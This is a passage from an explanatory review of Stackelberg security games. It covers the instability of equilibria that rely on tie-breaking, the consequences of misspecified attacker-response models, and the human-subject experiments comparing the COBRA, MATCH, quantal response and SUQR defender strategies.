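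In the smallest example, each player has two actions. The follower earns 1 for matching the leader's action and 0 otherwise, so the follower's best reply changes when the leader plays the first action half the time. The leader's payoffs are $a, b$ in the first row and $c, d$ in the second. At the switching point, the leader gets $(a+c)/2$ if the follower plays the first action and $(b+d)/2$ if the follower plays the second. These are equal only if $a + c = b + d$, and randomly drawn payoffs satisfy that equation with probability zero.

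The full theorem applies when both players' payoffs are drawn from a continuous random distribution. With probability one, the leader then has a single optimal commitment, which is either pure and stable or mixed and unstable. A commitment is unstable if the follower has another best response that would leave the leader worse off. If only the leader's payoffs are random and the follower's are fixed, a mixed optimum is still unstable, but a pure one may be unstable too.

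Bulinski and colleagues also bound how often the leader's loss is small when the follower chooses the best response that is worst for the leader. If the leader's payoffs are uniformly distributed between $-W$ and $W$, the probability that the optimum is mixed and this loss is at most $\Delta$ is no more than a constant times $\Delta/W$. This doesn't make large losses likely, because many games have a pure optimum and no such loss. The theorem doesn't cover security games, but the three-target game follows the same pattern. Its optimum is mixed, and the defender loses 10.98 points if the attacker breaks the tie in the worst way for the defender.

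### What a tie costs against a slightly random attacker

Rahman and colleagues calculate the average loss from a tie against logit attackers. Let $T$ be the set of targets tied for best under the SSE coverage $\hat{x}$. Logit shares depend only on differences in the attacker's value, so tied targets get equal shares of the attacks at every level of rationality $\lambda$.

Targets outside $T$ are worse for the attacker by at least some amount $\eta$. Together they attract at most $(n-1)e^{-\lambda\eta}$ of the attacks, where $n$ is the number of targets, and this shrinks to nothing as $\lambda$ grows. So for a nearly rational attacker, the defender's realised value approaches the plain average of $U_d(t)$ over $T$. The predicted value is the highest $U_d(t)$ in $T$, because of the tie-breaking rule. The difference is

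$$\Delta = \max_{t \in T} U_d(t) - \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} U_d(t).$$

This difference is zero only if the tied targets are all worth the same to the defender. In the three-target game it is 3.51 − (−3.80) = 7.31. All the targets in that game are tied, so the figure holds at every $\lambda$, not just in the limit. In simulated computer networks, Rahman and colleagues found differences of about half a point in one game and 17 points in another.

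With the SSE coverage, the error from ignoring randomness doesn't disappear as the attacker becomes more rational, because even slight randomness splits the tie evenly. This is odd if one thinks of logit response as a small correction to best response.

The result also doesn't depend much on the logit formula. Jiang and colleagues consider a broad family of models, regular quantal response, in which choice probabilities change smoothly and better options are always more likely. Every model in the family, including probit, gives equal probabilities to options of equal value, so the SSE coverage is worth −3.80 in this game under all of them. But the three targets aren't tied for a SUQR attacker, who doesn't choose by expected value.

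### Can the defender break the tie?

The standard defence of the tie-breaking rule is that the defender can slightly reduce coverage of the preferred target, making it strictly best for the attacker. *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2004) supports this. It showed that the payoffs a leader can get in equilibrium form an interval, and that in generic games, those without special coincidences among the payoffs, the interval is a single number. A leader in such a game can therefore get as close as desired to the optimistic value, even if ties go against it. Their later paper, *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (2010), also covers games with coincidences.

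Bulinski and colleagues explain why this doesn't contradict the claim that mixed optima are generically unstable. Von Stengel and Zamir's result is about the value a leader can approach by choosing well, whereas the instability theorem is about the particular strategy at which the optimistic calculation reaches that value. In the three-target game, the defender can get as near to 3.51 as she likes against a perfect best-responder, but only with coverages close to the SSE coverage, not the SSE coverage itself.

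The defence also depends on the attacker noticing a tiny difference and always acting on it. In the next table, target 2 is better than the other two targets by a chosen lead, and those two are equal.

| Lead of target 2 in attacker's value | Coverage of target 2 | Defender's value, best response | Share of logit attacks on target 2 | Defender's value, logit, λ = 0.76 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 | 3.51 (friendly ties) | 33.3% | −3.80 |
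| 0.01 | 0.64 | 3.50 | 33.5% | −3.79 |
| 1 | 0.59 | 2.64 | 51.7% | −2.07 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.90 | 83.0% | −0.34 |
| 5 | 0.40 | −0.83 | 95.7% | −1.04 |

A lead of 0.01 fixes the problem completely for one attacker but has almost no effect on the logit attacker, against whom the defender needs a lead of about 3 points. Each point of lead lowers the value of an attack on target 2 by 0.87.

Rahman and colleagues state more generally that the required lead is of order $1/\lambda$. If the defender wants target 2 to draw ten times as many attacks as each of the others, the lead must be $\ln(10)/\lambda$. At $\lambda = 0.76$ the lead is 3.0 points, and the defender gives up 2.6 points at target 2 to create it. At $\lambda = 7.6$ the lead is 0.3 points, and the defender gives up 0.26. They also point out that such steering is awkward because the coverage that makes an attack on the preferred target tolerable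 for the defender also deters the attacker, so the defender has to give up some of what made the target preferable.

As $\lambda$ grows, the necessary lead shrinks and the best attainable value rises towards the SSE value. Rahman and colleagues prove this for any finite game in which small adjustments can make the preferred reply strictly best. So the SSE value is a fair estimate of what a good strategy can earn against a very rational attacker, even where the SSE strategy earns far less.

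Sometimes no small adjustment works even against a perfect best-responder. Guo and colleagues give an example with four targets and one guard. A small adjustment works if the guard can stand anywhere, but not if the guard must follow one of four fixed schedules, a restriction like those air marshals face. The SSE then uses three of the schedules a third of the time each, and its predicted value for the defender is −1/3, which assumes that the attacker chooses target 2. Any small change to this plan makes another target more attractive than target 2, and the best value the defender can approach with such a change is −2/3. A different plan, which divides the time between the first and fourth schedules, gets close to −1/2.

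The error in this example is the assumption about ties, not a misjudgement of the attacker's rationality. It makes the defender choose the wrong plan and expect too much from it. Guo and colleagues warn that an agency relying on such an inflated figure may also buy too few guards, or the wrong kind. They prove that, in general, the value an SSE strategy can secure may be arbitrarily far below the best securable value.

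### Zero-sum games

Ties do no harm in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. If two targets are worth the same to the attacker, they are also worth the same to the defender, so the best tied payoff equals the average and $\Delta$ is zero. Bulinski and colleagues note that every SSE of a zero-sum game is stable. An attacker's mistake can only help the defender, so the attacker's choice can't bring the realised value of the SSE strategy below the prediction.

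Something similar holds for nearly zero-sum games. Jiang and colleagues generated games in which the two sides' payoffs were opposed to different degrees. As the games got closer to zero-sum, most of the methods they compared produced more similar strategies and more similar results for the defender.

However, a player who optimises against some other model gives up the cautious strategy's protection. Suppose that in a zero-sum game, two players each show heads or tails, and the first wins a point if the coins match and loses one if they don't. Tossing a fair coin guarantees the first player an average of 0. If she believes that her opponent shows heads 60% of the time, her best strategy is to show heads every round, with a predicted average of 0.2 points per round. But if her opponent always shows tails, she loses a point every round because she trusted the model.

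### Wrong parameter, wrong form, wrong payoffs

A designer can be wrong about a number in the response model, about the kind of model, or about what the attacker wants. The consequences differ a good deal in size. Take the defender who plans for logit attackers with $\lambda = 0.76$, uses coverage of 0.23, 0.48 and 0.29, and predicts −0.33. Working the three-target game through numerically gives:

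| True response | Realised value | Best attainable value | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit, λ = 0.55 | −1.06 | −1.04 | 0.02 |
| Perfect best response | 0.64 | 3.51 | 2.87 |
| SUQR, published weights | −2.07 | −1.57 | 0.50 |
| Logit, λ = 0.76, but target 3 pays the attacker 6 instead of 4 | −1.05 | −0.77 | 0.28 |

The first row uses the two values of $\lambda$ that Yang and colleagues estimated from different groups of people. The defender does 0.73 worse than predicted but could hardly have done better, since the best coverage for $\lambda = 0.55$ is nearly the same. A larger error in $\lambda$ does more harm. A defender who assumes $\lambda = 5$ gives target 2 a lead of only about one point and predicts a payoff of roughly 2.5. If the true value is 0.76, she gets about −2.2, when she could have got −0.33.

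Logit response approaches perfect best response as $\lambda$ grows, so the second row is also a parameter error, this time an underestimate of the attacker's $\lambda$. The defender does better than predicted but still has the largest regret in the table.

An error in the model's form is harder to correct, because no value of $\lambda$ turns logit response into SUQR. More data of the same kind would give the designer a more precise estimate of $\lambda$, but the model still wouldn't describe the attackers. As the comparison at even coverage showed, a model with the wrong form can fit past choices almost perfectly and then predict badly once the defender moves the guard.

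Errors in the payoffs matter most when the strategy relies on a tie between targets. Suppose the defender uses the SSE coverage against a perfect best-responder who values an unguarded target 1 at 3.1 instead of 3. Target 1 is then worth 1.135 to the attacker, just above the 1.05 of the others, so every attack goes there and the defender gets −7.45 instead of 3.51. With the coverage designed for logit attackers, the same error of 0.1 raises the odds of an attack on target 1 by only about 6%, and the defender's value against those attackers falls from −0.33 to −0.35.

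Jiang and colleagues consider random errors of this sort. Each target's error is drawn independently from the same smooth distribution with mean zero, and it shifts the attacker's covered and uncovered payoffs equally. If the attacker best-responds to the true payoffs, each of the three tied targets is equally likely to be the best one to attack. Averaged over possible errors, the SSE coverage earns −3.80, the same as against logit attackers.

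For any one attacker, however, the outcome has a one-in-three chance of being about 3.51 and a two-in-three chance of being about −7.46. If many attackers each have slightly different payoffs, their attacks will split evenly among the targets, so the designer couldn't tell from the attack counts whether the attackers were making random mistakes or choosing perfectly according to their own payoffs.

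### How large a loss can a small error cause?

If the attacker's response changes smoothly, the difference between predicted and realised value grows roughly in proportion to a small error in the model, while regret usually grows with the square of the error. This is because a smooth function is nearly flat around its maximum, so a coverage slightly off the best one earns almost as much. Halving a small error therefore roughly halves the difference and cuts the regret to about a quarter. This is why the defender in the first row of the last table had a prediction error of 0.73 but a regret of only 0.02.

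None of this applies to best response, where an arbitrarily small error can flip the attacker from one target to another. *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* (2023) observes that in leader-follower games generally, even slightly suboptimal responses can substantially reduce the leader's payoff from the SSE strategy. Logit response with a large $\lambda$ is smooth, but so steep near a tie that only very small errors have small effects.

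Steep slopes can also come from feedback between players. *Game-to-Real Gap* (Ferguson, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) studies games with no leader, in which every player plans with a private model of the situation. Each player computes an equilibrium of the game they think they are in and plays their part in it. The game-to-real gap is the cost a player incurs minus the cost that player predicted. For a defender, this corresponds to predicted value minus realised value.

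They work with quadratic network games, which economists and engineers use for markets and power grids. Player $i$ chooses a number $u_i$ and pays

$$J_i(u) = \tfrac{1}{2}u_i^2 - u_i\Big(\sum_j P_{ij}u_j + \epsilon_i\Big).$$

Here $P_{ij}$ is how strongly player $j$'s action affects player $i$, and $\epsilon_i$ is an outside influence, such as demand, which the players may forecast differently. These games are well behaved by the usual standards, with a single equilibrium that changes continuously with the forecasts. Even so, Ferguson and colleagues prove that for any limit on how much the forecasts differ, however small, and for any size of gap, there is a game in which every player's gap exceeds that size. The same is true if the players agree on the forecasts but differ slightly about $P$.

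Suppose two players each affect the other with strength $p$, so that $P_{12} = P_{21} = p$. Player 1 expects outside influences of 1 and −1, while player 2 expects both to be lower by 0.01. Ferguson and colleagues' formula puts the gap between player 1's predicted and actual cost at $0.01p/(1-p^2)$. At $p = 0.5$ the gap is 0.007, which hardly matters next to a predicted cost of −0.22. At $p = 0.99$ the gap is 0.50 and the predicted cost is −0.13, so player 1 makes a loss instead of the expected small gain. A difference of only 0.01 in the forecasts has this effect because each player's action depends on the other's, and when $p$ is close to 1 these repeated effects fade slowly and add up.

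For a given game the gap has a ceiling, however. If no two forecasts differ by more than $\delta$, then

$$J_i(u^\circ) - J_i(u^{(i)}) \le \frac{\delta\,\|\epsilon^{(i)}\| \sum_{j \ne i}\|P_{ij}\|}{\sigma_{\min}(I-P)^2},$$

where $u^{(i)}$ is what player $i$ predicts that everyone will do, $u^\circ$ is what they all do, and $\epsilon^{(i)}$ is player $i$'s forecast. The quantity $\sigma_{\min}(I-P)$, the smallest singular value of that matrix, is small when feedback is strong. In the example with two players it is $1-p$. The ceiling is proportional to the error $\delta$, so halving the disagreement halves it, but the multiplier can be enormous.

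A wrong forecast about a less central player can do more damage than one about the most central player, so it isn't obvious which errors a player should try hardest to avoid. In an example with ten players, Ferguson and colleagues give player 4 a wrong forecast about one other player at a time. A mistake about player 5, the most central in the network by a standard measure, produces a gap of 3.11, while the same mistake about the less central player 3 produces a gap of 3.78. The damage depends on how much player 4's influence on the network overlaps with that of the misjudged player, and ordinary measures of importance don't measure this overlap.

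Unlike in security games, everyone in these games plans at once and actions vary continuously. The numbers don't apply to patrols, but they make it hard to argue that a nearly correct model must give a nearly correct prediction.

### When a wrong model helps

When the defender commits only once, as in the security games so far, regret can't be negative, so a wrong model never beats the right one. That argument fails in some games with several rounds. Salinas-Rodriguez, Rogers and Li (2025), in *When the Correct Model Fails*, study a leader and a follower who jointly steer a system, such as two robots trying not to collide. The leader announces a plan based on a belief about how the follower responds. Partway through, the leader computes a new plan for the remaining steps, whether or not it has updated that belief.

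In one example, the game lasts five steps and the leader plans again at step 3. A leader who believes the truth throughout has a total loss of 1,493.9. The total is 1,390.6 for a leader who wrongly thinks, throughout the game, that effort adds less to the follower's loss than it does. The mistaken leader pushes less at the start, and the follower pushes harder to make up for it. As a result, the leader's loss is 215 lower over the first three steps, though it is 112 higher afterwards.

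The correct belief does worse because the leader uses it to compute a five-step plan but doesn't carry out the whole plan. The opening moves were the best start to the full plan, but at step 3 the leader recalculates, finds a plan that now looks better, and drops the rest of the original. Economists call such a plan time-inconsistent. The early moves may have been worthwhile only because of later moves that the leader no longer makes. If the leader planned once and kept to the plan, the correct belief would again give the lowest cost.

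This can also happen without replanning. In another example, the leader uses a feedback rule, where each move depends on the current state, and works it out step by step, taking its own later moves as given. The rule is time-consistent, meaning that a leader who recalculates gets the same rule, but it may not be the best one overall because the leader never considers changing several steps together. Salinas-Rodriguez and colleagues prove that whenever a better rule exists, some false belief about the follower leads to a lower cost. In their eight-step example, a leader who greatly overestimates how much the follower cares about the outcome does almost nothing. The mistake acts as a commitment that the leader's planning method couldn't otherwise produce. The follower takes on more of the work, and the leader's cost falls from 347.2 to 299.4.

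Salinas-Rodriguez and colleagues ran 1,000 simulated encounters for each comparison, with followers who chased the leader, ignored it or avoided it. When the follower chased or avoided the leader, a wrong belief about the follower sometimes gave the lowest cost. On average, though, the correct belief stayed closest to the lowest cost in each run, and wrong beliefs led to much higher costs. It would therefore be a mistake to adopt a wrong belief on purpose in the hope of doing better.

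## What happened when these strategies were tried against people?

Between 2010 and 2013, Tambe's group tested these strategies on paid volunteers who played the attacker. COBRA beat the SSE, and a strategy built on quantal response then beat COBRA. MATCH, which uses no fitted model of choice, beat the quantal-response strategy, and a strategy built on SUQR later beat MATCH.

### The test game

Most of these experiments used an online game called The Guards and The Treasure, which Yang and colleagues modelled on the eight terminals of Los Angeles airport. The player sees eight gates and knows that three of them have a guard, but not which three. For each gate, the screen shows the probability of a guard and what the player and the defender would each gain or lose there. The player then opens one gate. A program acts as the defender and places the guards at random, using the probabilities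 set by the strategy being tested.

A payoff structure is a full set of payoffs for the eight gates. In each structure, the same people usually play against the coverages of several rival strategies. The researchers score a coverage by averaging, over people, the defender's expected value $U_d(t)$ at the gate each person chose. This estimates the realised value without the random variation from where the guards happened to stand.

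The players came from Mechanical Turk and played for small stakes. Yang and colleagues paid them 50 cents plus one cent per point, for an average bonus of $1.45 over 40 games. Players learned their results only at the end, so they couldn't adjust their play. In the 2012 and 2013 experiments, everyone also played two games in which one gate was obviously best, and the researchers discarded the results of anyone who didn't choose it.

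### Perfect best response against near-best response

In 2010, Pita and colleagues used an earlier version of the game, with pirates guarding doors, to compare COBRA with the SSE, maximin and an even spread of guards. The players were 218 engineering students at the University of Southern California, who played a total of 2,960 games. Before choosing a door, a player either watched the guards for 0, 5 or 20 rounds or read the exact probabilities on the screen.

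In the first payoff structure, the SSE had a predicted value of 0.39. Only 12.5% of the students who knew the exact probabilities picked the door this prediction relied on, and the defender actually got −2.19. Maximin guarantees about −1.63 in this structure, so the defender would have done better to assume nothing about the attacker. One version of COBRA earned −0.33.

In the third structure, where ties were less dangerous for the defender, the SSE beat every rival, including COBRA, by a statistically significant margin when students knew the probabilities. Pita and colleagues then tried another setting of COBRA on 40 new people and got −1.35, compared with −1.5 for the SSE. They looked for that setting because COBRA had lost, so this is weaker evidence than a win at the first attempt. The fourth structure was zero-sum, so the SSE, maximin and COBRA without anchoring all gave the same strategy.

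COBRA's anchoring parameter $\alpha$ should be 0 for players who can read the exact probabilities. Yet in the first two structures, versions with $\alpha$ fixed at 0.37 and 0.54 did better against such players than the version with $\alpha = 0$. Pita and colleagues suggest that people struggle to reason about coverage that is spread in a complicated way, and that a higher $\alpha$ makes it simpler. A higher $\alpha$ may also have moved the guards to better places by chance, so these versions could have done well even if the psychology behind them was wrong.

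Anchoring had a clearer effect when students saw nothing before choosing. In the second structure, the defender earned −1.46 with $\alpha = 0$ and 0.7 with $\alpha = 1$. The $\alpha = 1$ strategy permanently guards the three doors with the highest rewards. Anyone who watched for a few days would learn which doors are always guarded, so the strategy works only against attackers who don't watch first.

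### Quantal response and prospect theory against COBRA

Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2011), in *Improved Computational Models of Human Behavior in Security Games*, first tested quantal response and prospect theory on 40 people. The full study, published in 2013, compared ten coverages in each of seven payoff structures and aimed for at least 80 people per game. Yang and colleagues list every coverage and the share of people who chose each gate, so it is possible to work out roughly what the defender earned:

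| Payoff structure | SSE, predicted | SSE, realised | Prospect theory | Maximin | COBRA | Quantal response, λ = 0.76 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.67 | −1.59 | −0.76 | −0.55 | −0.38 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 5.80 | −0.15 | −0.85 | −0.19 | 0.13 | 1.27 |
| 3 | 3.12 | −0.67 | −0.83 | −1.18 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 4.90 | −2.06 | −1.89 | −1.21 | −1.13 | −0.13 |
| 5 | 0.44 | −1.32 | −2.05 | −1.31 | −0.79 | −0.62 |
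| 6 | 0.84 | −0.97 | −0.98 | −1.36 | −1.11 | −0.68 |
| 7 | −0.25 | −1.85 | −1.89 | −1.77 | −1.25 | −1.04 |
| Average | 2.50 | −1.23 | −1.32 | −1.08 | −0.64 | −0.13 |

On average, the SSE earned 3.7 points less than predicted and slightly less than maximin. It did clearly better than maximin in structures 3 and 6, clearly worse in 1 and 4, and about the same in the other three.

In Structure 1, the SSE coverage made all eight gates worth about 1.65 to the attacker. If people had split evenly among them, the defender would have earned −0.84. But 36% of people chose gate 8, which was guarded only 7% of the time and where the defender lost 5 points if an attack was unguarded. Most of the gap between the predicted and actual results came from the tie between gates, and the rest came from people's preference for lightly guarded gates.

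Prospect theory did even worse than the SSE on average. It shares the SSE's weakness of predicting that every attacker will pick the same gate. Fitting its parameters to the choices of 80 earlier players didn't help. In structure 1, the fitted version earned −1.05, while the version with standard parameter values from psychology earned −0.76. Adding a margin for error did help. When Yang and colleagues planned for an attack on any gate whose prospect was close to the best, as COBRA does with expected value, the standard version improved from −0.76 to −0.20.

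Quantal response with λ = 0.76 was the best of these strategies. It beat maximin and prospect theory in all seven structures, the SSE in six and COBRA in five, counting only differences significant at the 10% level or better. The version with λ = 0.55 had a similar record.

Quantal response did better than COBRA partly because it sometimes guarded gates that should attract few people. In Structure 2, the eight-target game discussed earlier, COBRA leaves the unattractive gate 6 unguarded. About 14% of people chose that gate, perhaps because they liked the certainty of winning a point, and the defender lost 6 points each time. Only 2% chose it against the quantal response strategy, which guards it some of the time.

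In structure 1, quantal response had a predicted value of about 0.22 and a realised value of 0.21. The close match was partly luck, since the model predicted that 40% of people would choose gate 4 and 18% gate 6, but the actual shares were 30% and 33%. These errors largely cancelled out because the defender's values at the popular gates were similar.

Yang and colleagues also tested the version of quantal response that gives extra weight to the least guarded gate. They had 80 people play four new payoff structures, chosen because the extra weight changed the coverage a lot. In two of the structures, ordinary quantal response rarely guarded a gate where an attack would hurt the defender badly. With λ = 0.76, it covered one such gate only 5% of the time, and 16% of people chose that gate. The extra weight raised coverage there to 35%, and nobody chose it. The new version did significantly better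 in both of these structures. There was no significant difference in the other two, where the least guarded gate mattered little to the defender.

### When refitting the model makes things worse

Players in these games knew the exact coverage, but those in *Toward Addressing Human Behavior with Observational Uncertainty in Security Games* (Pita, Yang and colleagues, 2011) saw only five examples of where the guards had stood. The comparison of quantal response with COBRA, in one experiment with 33 people and another with 37, was inconclusive because none of the differences was statistically significant.

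One strategy failed in the second experiment after Pita and colleagues refitted λ to the choices from the first. λ fell from 0.76 to 0.12, which describes attackers who choose almost at random. A defender who expects such attackers has little reason to guard tempting gates and can concentrate on those where an attack would do the most harm. In one payoff structure, coverage of gate 4, where an attacker could win 9 points, fell from 44% to 15%. The gate's expected value to the attacker rose from about 1.5 to 6.4, and half of the 18 players chose it.

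The low λ was estimated from people's choices under other coverages. It poorly predicted their choices when one gate was obviously attractive, a situation the defender created by trusting the estimate.

### A strategy with no fitted model wins

In 2012 a new strategy, MATCH, emerged as a rival to quantal response. It assumes that the attacker best-responds, but limits the defender's losses if the attacker doesn't. In the version tested, an attacker who gives up one point by choosing a worse gate can lower the defender's score by at most one point.

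In *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, Pita, John and colleagues had 363 people play 8,823 games in 104 payoff structures, where earlier studies had used at most ten. Four of the structures came from Yang and colleagues. MATCH did significantly better than quantal response in two of these, and the other two showed no significant difference. Pita and colleagues chose the remaining 100 from 1,000 they had generated, so that the two strategies ranged from nearly identical to very different. MATCH did significantly better in 42 of these and quantal response in 6, with no significant difference in the other 52. With 100 comparisons at the 5% level, chance alone would give each strategy two or three significant wins, which could account for much of quantal response's total but not MATCH's.

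A chi-squared test rejected the quantal response model's predictions in 83 of the 100 structures, so the obvious explanation is that people don't follow the model. But in the other 17, quantal response won three, MATCH won two and 12 were undecided, so an acceptable fit gave quantal response little advantage. However, each structure had only 25 to 42 players, too few for the test to reveal moderate errors in the model.

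Because λ = 0.75, the value used in this comparison, may have been wrong for these games, Pita and colleagues re-estimated λ separately for 15 of the structures and got values from 0.01 to 1.39. They then had 41 people play against MATCH and the refitted strategies. MATCH still won significantly in eight structures, and there was no significant winner in the other seven. The test rejected the refitted model in all 15.

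All 15 structures came from the 42 that MATCH had already won, so the comparison doesn't show how much refitting would help in general. Within those structures, though, quantal response had the advantage of a λ fitted to people's choices in the same game, which no police force would have. Pita and colleagues had not tuned MATCH at all.

MATCH also won on the structure with a λ of 0.01, which partly resembles the failure at gate 4. The new estimate moved about half of all the guard time, so the defender was relying on choices people had made under a very different coverage.

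### A different model wins back the lead

If MATCH could win without data on how people choose, there was no clear reason to collect such data. Nguyen and colleagues replied in 2013 with SUQR, which had already predicted people's choices much better than plain quantal response. Their experiments involved 547 people and 11,102 games.

The first comparison tested the SUQR strategy against MATCH in 22 payoff structures, with at least 45 online players in each. The SUQR strategy had the higher average in 16 structures. It was significantly better in 13 and significantly worse in one, with no significant difference in the other eight. This reversed the previous year's result. The defender was again optimising against a model with random errors, and the main change was in what the model assumed people care about.

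Nguyen and colleagues then improved MATCH in two ways. One version measures the attacker's loss with SUQR's weighted sum instead of expected value. Another keeps expected value but uses SUQR to choose how much the defender may lose for each point the attacker gives up. A third makes both changes. The table counts only significant results among the 22 structures.

| Version of MATCH | Record against original MATCH | Record against the SUQR strategy |
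|---|---|---|
| Original | n/a | 1 win, 13 losses |
| With SUQR's weighted sum | 11 wins, 3 losses | 2 wins, 8 losses |
| With the loss limit chosen using SUQR | 6 wins, 1 loss | 2 wins, 8 losses |
| With both | 8 wins, 1 loss | 3 wins, 5 losses |

With both improvements, MATCH nearly caught up. The SUQR strategy won five of the 22 comparisons, MATCH won three, and 14 were undecided. Much of SUQR's original lead therefore seems to have come from its information about people, which a cautious strategy can use too. Nguyen and colleagues still prefer the SUQR strategy because it won slightly more often and because tuning MATCH takes a lot of computation in large games. The second reason is stronger, since a difference of two wins is hardly a clear lead.

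### From online players to intelligence experts

People earning a few cents on Mechanical Turk may not think like someone planning an attack on an airport, so Nguyen and colleagues recruited 27 current and former members of an elite Israeli intelligence unit as a closer substitute. These recruits played in the same 22 payoff structures, and the SUQR strategy still used the weights fitted to the online players.

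The experts played better than the online players had, earning more on average in 34 of 44 games. But when Nguyen and colleagues fitted plain quantal response to both groups, λ was only modestly higher for the experts (0.91) than for the online players (0.77), and the experts were still far from perfect best response. Against them, the SUQR strategy did better than the SSE in all 22 structures, significantly so in 19.

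SUQR's lead over MATCH mostly disappeared. The SUQR strategy won significantly in six structures and lost in three, with no significant difference in the other 13. Some of the drop from 13 wins is expected, because a test with fewer players produces fewer significant results. But the SUQR strategy also had the higher average in only 11 of the 22 structures, down from 16, and a smaller sample alone wouldn't cause that. The weights taken from online players were good enough to beat a strategy that assumed perfect rationality, but they gave little advantage over MATCH, which was already cautious.

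Nguyen and colleagues also fitted new weights to the experts' choices, and later to online players in a larger game with 24 targets and nine guards:

| Players | Coverage | Attacker's reward | Attacker's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online, 8 targets | −9.85 | 0.37 | 0.15 |
| Experts, 8 targets | −11.0 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| Online, 24 targets | −15.29 | 0.53 | 0.34 |

All three weights are larger for the experts, which means their choices were less random. The weight on the penalty differs most. If the penalty at a gate becomes one point milder, the odds of an attack there rise by 16% with the online players' weights and by 42% with the experts'. A defender who used the online players' weights would therefore underestimate how much the experts disliked large penalties. Nguyen and colleagues had too little access to the experts to test a strategy built on the new weights.

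They could run that test in the larger game. With the old weights, the SUQR strategy won significantly in 8 of 22 structures and lost in 3. They then refitted the weights to 388 choices from that experiment. In a new comparison, the strategy won 11 and lost 1, and it had the higher average in 18 structures, up from 14. The old weights already worked to some extent, but a fairly small amount of data from the right setting still seems to have been worth collecting.

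The pirate game provides another check, because its first and third structures have the same payoffs as structures 5 and 7 of Yang and colleagues. In the first, the SSE earned −2.19 against students and −1.32 against online players, while the same version of COBRA earned −0.33 and −0.79. COBRA won both times, but its lead shrank from 1.86 points to 0.53. The third structure was the exception among the student results, where the SSE won significantly. Against online players, the SSE earned −1.85 in that structure and a version of COBRA earned −1.25. Some of this is noise, since there were only 40 students per game. Even so, a result from one group in one payoff structure is a weak basis for choosing a strategy.

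### How the choice of games affects the scores

The researchers deliberately picked games in which the strategies differed. This makes sense because two nearly identical coverages earn nearly the same, and comparing them wastes the players' time. But it also means the win counts don't show how often one strategy would beat another in typical games.

In 2010, Pita and colleagues chose three of their four structures so that small departures from the SSE's prediction would hurt the defender. Yang and colleagues chose four of their seven structures from 1,000 generated at random, after discarding about three-quarters because some or all of the strategies were too alike. Nguyen and colleagues took two structures for each of 11 degrees of conflict between the two sides' payoffs, one where the strategies differed most and one where the difference was middling, so half of their 22 structures are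 extreme cases by design.

In less extreme games, the choice between the better strategies may matter much less. In the four structures that Pita and colleagues borrowed from Yang and colleagues, the coverage that MATCH and quantal response gave to any gate never differed by more than 12.6 percentage points.

The sequence of winners isn't a full ranking either. Each new strategy was mainly compared with the previous winner, and its designers already knew how that winner had failed. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, didn't compare the SUQR strategy with COBRA or maximin. Given the earlier results, it probably would have beaten both, but those results came from different payoff structures and participants. The SSE's poor record is better established, because it did badly against students, online players and intelligence experts, and in comparison with several other strategies.

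## Does a model that predicts people better produce a better strategy?

SUQR predicted people's choices better than plain quantal response did, and the strategy built on it usually earned more. Most designers expect a model that predicts better to produce a better strategy. They collect choices that people made under some earlier coverage, fit several models to part of them, and build the strategy on whichever model best predicts the rest.

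The main reason for judging models by their predictions is that predictions are easier to test. One set of recorded choices is enough to score any number of models, while measuring what a strategy earns requires new people to play against it. For police or park rangers, it means changing the patrols for months. There is also some reason to expect better predictions to produce better strategies, because a model that was right about everything would give the best possible strategy. But every real model is wrong about something, and some mistakes reduce the defender's payoff far more than others.

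### Which errors cost the defender anything?

Let $x^*$ be the best coverage against the true response $q^*$, and $\hat{x}$ the coverage that looks best under the assumed model $\hat{q}$. The regret of $\hat{x}$ splits into three parts:

$$\left[V(x^*; q^*) - V(x^*; \hat{q})\right] + \left[V(x^*; \hat{q}) - V(\hat{x}; \hat{q})\right] + \left[V(\hat{x}; \hat{q}) - V(\hat{x}; q^*)\right]$$

The middle part is never positive, because $\hat{x}$ has the highest value under the assumed model. So the regret is at most the amount by which the model undervalues the best coverage, plus the amount by which it overvalues the chosen one.

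Designers usually measure a model's accuracy at the guard coverage that was in use when people made their choices. The optimisation then moves the guards, often a long way, so attackers face a situation that is absent from the data. This is what went wrong when Pita and colleagues refitted $\lambda$ to 0.12 and the new strategy left gate 4 thinly guarded.

Even at the right coverage, a model can predict people better without producing a better strategy. If two targets are worth the same to the defender, confusing them doesn't make the defender worse off. But a standard accuracy score penalises that mistake as heavily as confusing a target where an attack would be harmless with one where it would be disastrous.

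### Predictive reliability

*Beware the Soothsayer* (Ford, Nguyen and colleagues, 2015) checked whether better predictions had gone with better results. For each game and each set of people's choices in it, the paper correlated the models' prediction errors on those choices with what the defender earned when people played against the strategy built on each model. If accuracy is a good guide to earnings, this correlation across models should be strongly negative. The paper's measure, predictive reliability, is the share of these correlations that fall below −0.70.

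They first applied it to the 24-target experiment by Nguyen and colleagues. Predictive reliability was 91% when they scored each model by its largest error on any target, and 85% when they used its average error.

These figures rest on only two models, plain quantal response and SUQR. A straight line always fits two points, so every correlation was either −1 or +1 and the cut-off of −0.70 had no effect. With 11 games and three sets of choices for each, 91% means that the more accurate model also had the better strategy in 30 of 33 comparisons, where chance would give about half. The three comparisons within each game also share the same two earnings figures, so only 11 pairs of strategies were compared. This is decent evidence for choosing SUQR over quantal response in this game, but not for ranking a larger set of models by accuracy.

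Ford and colleagues then ran their own experiment on a harder problem, a network security game. An attacker, such as a smuggler, picks a route through a road network from one of two starting points to one of three destinations, worth 3, 5 and 8 points. The defender places checkpoints on the roads at random. If the route crosses a checkpoint, both sides get 0. Otherwise the attacker gets the destination's points and the defender loses the same number. Routes can share roads, so one checkpoint may guard several routes.

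They generated 100 random graphs at each of three densities and kept the five at each density for which the candidate strategies differed most, 15 in all. Of the 551 people they recruited on Mechanical Turk, 394 finished every graph and passed two attention checks, which excluded anyone who chose a route that was certain to have a checkpoint. Each person faced one of eight defender strategies. One was maximin, and the other seven came from fitted models: quantal response, SUQR, and two extensions of SUQR that also include the length of a route and how well connected its junctions are.

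Most routes drew almost no attacks, and on average three routes per graph drew 70% of them. The average error was therefore about 3 percentage points for every model, so it could not be used to tell the models apart. Ford and colleagues instead used the largest error and two measures limited to routes that drew at least 10% of attacks. Predictive reliability was 23%, 24% and 22%.

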